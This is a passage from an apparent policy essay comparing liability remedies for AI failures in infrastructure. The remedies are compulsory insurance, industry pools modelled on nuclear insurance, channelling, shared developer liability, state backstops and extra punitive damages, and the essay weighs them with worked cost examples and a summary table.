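This can make the first payments very fast. During the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They paid about $71 million in all, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. No American accident has exceeded the site insurance,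 so the pool remains untested.

#### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it protects reactor owners from the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. For a similar accident at an American site, the cap would be $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, so Congress would have to decide who paid for nearly half of the damage.

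The value of the subsidy depends on how likely such accidents are. If a reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected cost of the damage above the usual $16.3 billion cap would be about $840,000 a year. The average insurance premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million. If the accident were ten times less likely, the subsidy would be ten times smaller.

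Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a reliable source of money. They have a point, because without the cap, an owner worth $5 billion that owed $100 billion would go bankrupt, and victims would get less than the pool provides. The critics are right that the industry escapes part of its costs, but a larger pool or a fee for the cap's protection would be a better remedy than unlimited liability for one owner.

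A less obvious weakness is that the pool charges every reactor equally, including the one that had the accident, so the careless owner pays about one ninety-fifth of the pool's share. Owners still have a strong reason to avoid accidents, because an accident could cost them their licence and a reactor worth billions of dollars. The pool also gives them a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they set up a joint institute to inspect plants, though partly to avoid stricter regulation.

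### Where AI in infrastructure differs

A national pool for air traffic control would have too few members. The United States has 95 covered reactors but only one main air traffic control operator, the FAA, which would make up most of the pool. Countries could instead form an international pool by treaty. There are enough power companies for a national pool.

Even a large pool could fail if its members used the same model. After a reactor accident, the other owners can usually still pay, but one bad update could disrupt 20 of a pool's 100 power companies on the same day. If each caused $1 billion in damage, the total would exceed the $15 billion nuclear pool, and those 20 companies would be dealing with their own failures when they were expected to pay. A pool should therefore limit how many of its members rely on one model, or charge them more if they do.

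Members would also disagree about their shares, because they have no agreed failure rates. An annual premium of $1.1 million for $500 million of nuclear cover would pay for a total loss about once every 450 years, ignoring the insurer's other costs and investment income. Insurers can base that price on decades of reactor records, but they have no similar records for AI controllers.

Software is cheaper to replace than a reactor. An operator whose AI controller causes a disaster may be able to restore an earlier version the same afternoon, so it loses less than a reactor owner would. An AI pool should therefore charge the member at fault a much larger share.

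Finally, no instrument can detect that AI caused an outage the way one can detect radiation. Lawmakers can avoid disputes over whether AI was the cause by making whoever runs a function liable for its failure. The operator of aircraft separation, for example, would be liable whether the failure was caused by a model, a router or a tired controller.

#### Channelling for AI

In the dispute over the November 2026 ground stop, channelling would have let passengers claim from one party while the others argued.

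However, a supplier protected from claims has less reason to fix its product, so the operator should be able to recover money from a careless supplier after the families have been paid. The technical dispute would then continue between organisations with engineers and lawyers.

Operators should also remain liable when an intruder uses their system to cause harm. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate, and argue that the same should apply to AI companies. This is convincing for an operator that left its control network exposed, but less so for a developer that had no way of knowing how a customer had connected its model.

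### Shared liability among AI developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a pool of frontier AI developers. If one caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. The proposal is based on the American system in which insurers pay the claims of a bankrupt competitor.

If the $5 billion firm in the $100 billion example is a developer, its competitors would owe the other $95 billion, an expected bill of $95 million a year. The $20 million safety measure the firm rejected would save its competitors $47.5 million a year, so they would gain even if they paid for it themselves. They could also refuse to share safety tools or cheap insurance with a developer that took too many risks.

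They can do this only if they know what the developer is doing. Companies guard their models closely, and competition law may discourage them from making agreements with each other. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption for safety agreements. This could help, but regulators would have to check that companies did not use it to keep out new competitors.

He would set each developer's share by its riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These factors reflect a company's size better than its danger. A small model that controls chlorine could be riskier than a huge one that mostly drafts emails. For infrastructure, it would make more sense to charge by what the system does, how many people it serves and how good its fallback is.

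One objection is that developers will be less careful if their competitors pay for their disasters. Friedman replies that the careless firm would first have to use up everything it owned, and that firms already take such risks at the public's expense. He is right that the scheme makes this problem no worse if competitors pay only after the firm's assets run out. The objection is stronger under another option he considers, in which the government makes competitors pay earlier to keep an important developer in business.

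### A state backstop

A state backstop is a promise by the government to pay losses above a certain amount. The Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have called for a US backstop for AI. Congress gave aviation similar help after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and created a fund that paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead.

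A government can borrow more than any insurer and can pay before a court has settled who was at fault. But if it covers the remaining $95 billion for free, the $5 billion firm still has the same expected bill of $5 million a year. The government could charge a fee, although it would have the same trouble as insurers in setting the price. A fair fee would be $95 million a year if the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, but only $9.5 million if it is 1 in 10,000. If the government started with the higher fee and lowered it as the operator produced better evidence of safety, the operator would have a reason to test.

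### Extra damages in smaller cases

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should charge AI developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When a system caused a smaller accident that its developer could pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the much larger, uninsurable harm the same conduct had risked.

Suppose the $5 billion firm averages one smaller accident every two years, each caused by the kind of fault that could cause the $100 billion loss. Over two years, the firm escapes $190 million of expected liability. If the court adds $190 million to the damages in each smaller case, the firm's expected liability matches the full expected harm.

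This is the only one of the six remedies designed to make a firm pay for a disaster that would leave nobody able to pay. But it works only if smaller accidents fairly indicate the larger risk. If a system ran for years without such accidents and then failed everywhere at once, the developer would have paid nothing extra. Judges and juries would also have to estimate a probability that insurers cannot. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. Weil would drop the malice or recklessness requirement in such cases.

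A regulator could apply the same idea to near misses, but it should charge only for those that software finds in the logs. If it also charged for near misses known only from controllers' reports, controllers could come under pressure to stop reporting them.

### A collision and a national outage

The remedies work very differently depending on how many people share the loss. Suppose one failure causes a collision that kills 150 people, with losses of $500 million, and another causes a national power cut that costs 50 million people $200 each, or $10 billion in total. The table uses the nuclear amounts for the insurance and the pool, and assumes the firm at fault is worth $5 billion.

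| Remedy | Collision: who pays, and how fast | Outage: who pays, and how fast | Incentive to prevent the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, in months or years if it disputes fault | The insurer pays only $500 million, or $10 per person | Strong if premiums reflect care |
| Industry pool | The site insurance is enough | Other operators pay $9.5 billion over about four years | Operators watch one another, but equal shares protect the careless one |
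| Channelling | The operator, with first payments possible within weeks | The operator, until its money and insurance run out | Strong for a private operator, weaker for its suppliers |
| Shared developer liability | The developer at fault, after a settlement or trial | The developer at fault pays $5 billion and its competitors the rest, probably after years in court | Developers watch one another |
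| State backstop | The loss is probably below the threshold | The treasury, within weeks if the payments are fixed | Weak unless the operator pays a fee based on risk |
| Extra damages | The firm at fault pays more than the loss, probably after years in court | Victims gain nothing extra if the firm is already bankrupt | Strong if smaller accidents reveal the larger risk |

Channelling and compulsory insurance are enough for the collision, because there are few claimants, their losses are large, and the law already recognises claims for death. European law requires airlines to make an advance payment to a bereaved family within 15 days of identifying who is entitled to it. An operator of an AI controller could have the same duty.

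Losses from the outage are harder to compensate because most victims have lost only money, and negligence law usually gives them no claim. A larger pool does not help victims whom nobody has a legal duty to pay. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues for strict liability for advanced AI, with the company that hosts a model and the company that uses it each liable for the whole loss. But he acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical harm rather than financial loss. Friedman notes that his own scheme has little effect if courts rarely find the first firm liable.

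Even if the law recognised these claims, checking them one by one would be wasteful. Checking 50 million claims at $50 each would cost $2.5 billion, a quarter of the compensation. A fixed payment for each day without service, credited to every customer's bill, would avoid most of that cost. British electricity distributors already owe customers set sums for many long power cuts. Fixed payments would overpay some people and badly underpay others, so anyone injured should still be able to claim the full loss.

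The operator should pay the first part of these fixed sums itself, so that every outage costs it something. A pool or a backstop could pay the rest. Charging the operator is less effective when it is a public agency, because taking hundreds of millions of dollars from the FAA's budget could leave it with fewer controllers. Losing the permit to use the system is a better penalty for an agency.

### Would heavy liability keep out safer systems?

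Suppose controllers' mistakes cost the public $100 million a year, and an AI system with the same running costs would reduce this to $50 million. The Treasury pays for the controllers' mistakes, but the supplier must pay for the system's, so the supplier adds $50 million to its price. The agency sees only that the AI is $50 million more expensive, so it keeps the controllers, even though the AI would be safer and would have been chosen if liability were treated the same way for both.

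American makers of small aircraft argued that something similar had happened to them. Annual deliveries fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and the makers blamed lawsuits, many of them over old aircraft. That year Congress barred most claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna then resumed making small piston aircraft, which it had stopped doing in 1986. Fuel prices, taxes and a weak economy also reduced sales, so the figures do not show how much of the decline came from liability. But heavy liability probably kept some pilots in older aircraft for longer. Kierans and colleagues argue that strict requirements have not stifled innovation in aviation, but they mean documentation and outside checks, which cost much less than a large judgment.

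The best reply is to charge both services for the harm they cause. If the agency also had to count the $100 million cost of its controllers' mistakes, the AI system would be $50 million cheaper. Liability blocks the safer system in this example because it applies to the AI system but not to the controllers.

Uncertainty remains a problem even with equal treatment. An insurer with little evidence about the AI system might charge $120 million to cover it, and the agency would then keep its controllers even if the system's true cost was $50 million. Part of that premium may reflect a real danger, since a fault in the AI could affect every control centre at once. The rest reflects missing evidence, which the supplier can provide through a long shadow trial.

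For a fee, the government could cover some of the uncertain risk until a fixed end date while that evidence accumulates. The end date may be the hardest part to keep. Congress originally authorised the nuclear scheme for ten years but has extended it five times, and it can now cover new reactors until the end of 2065.
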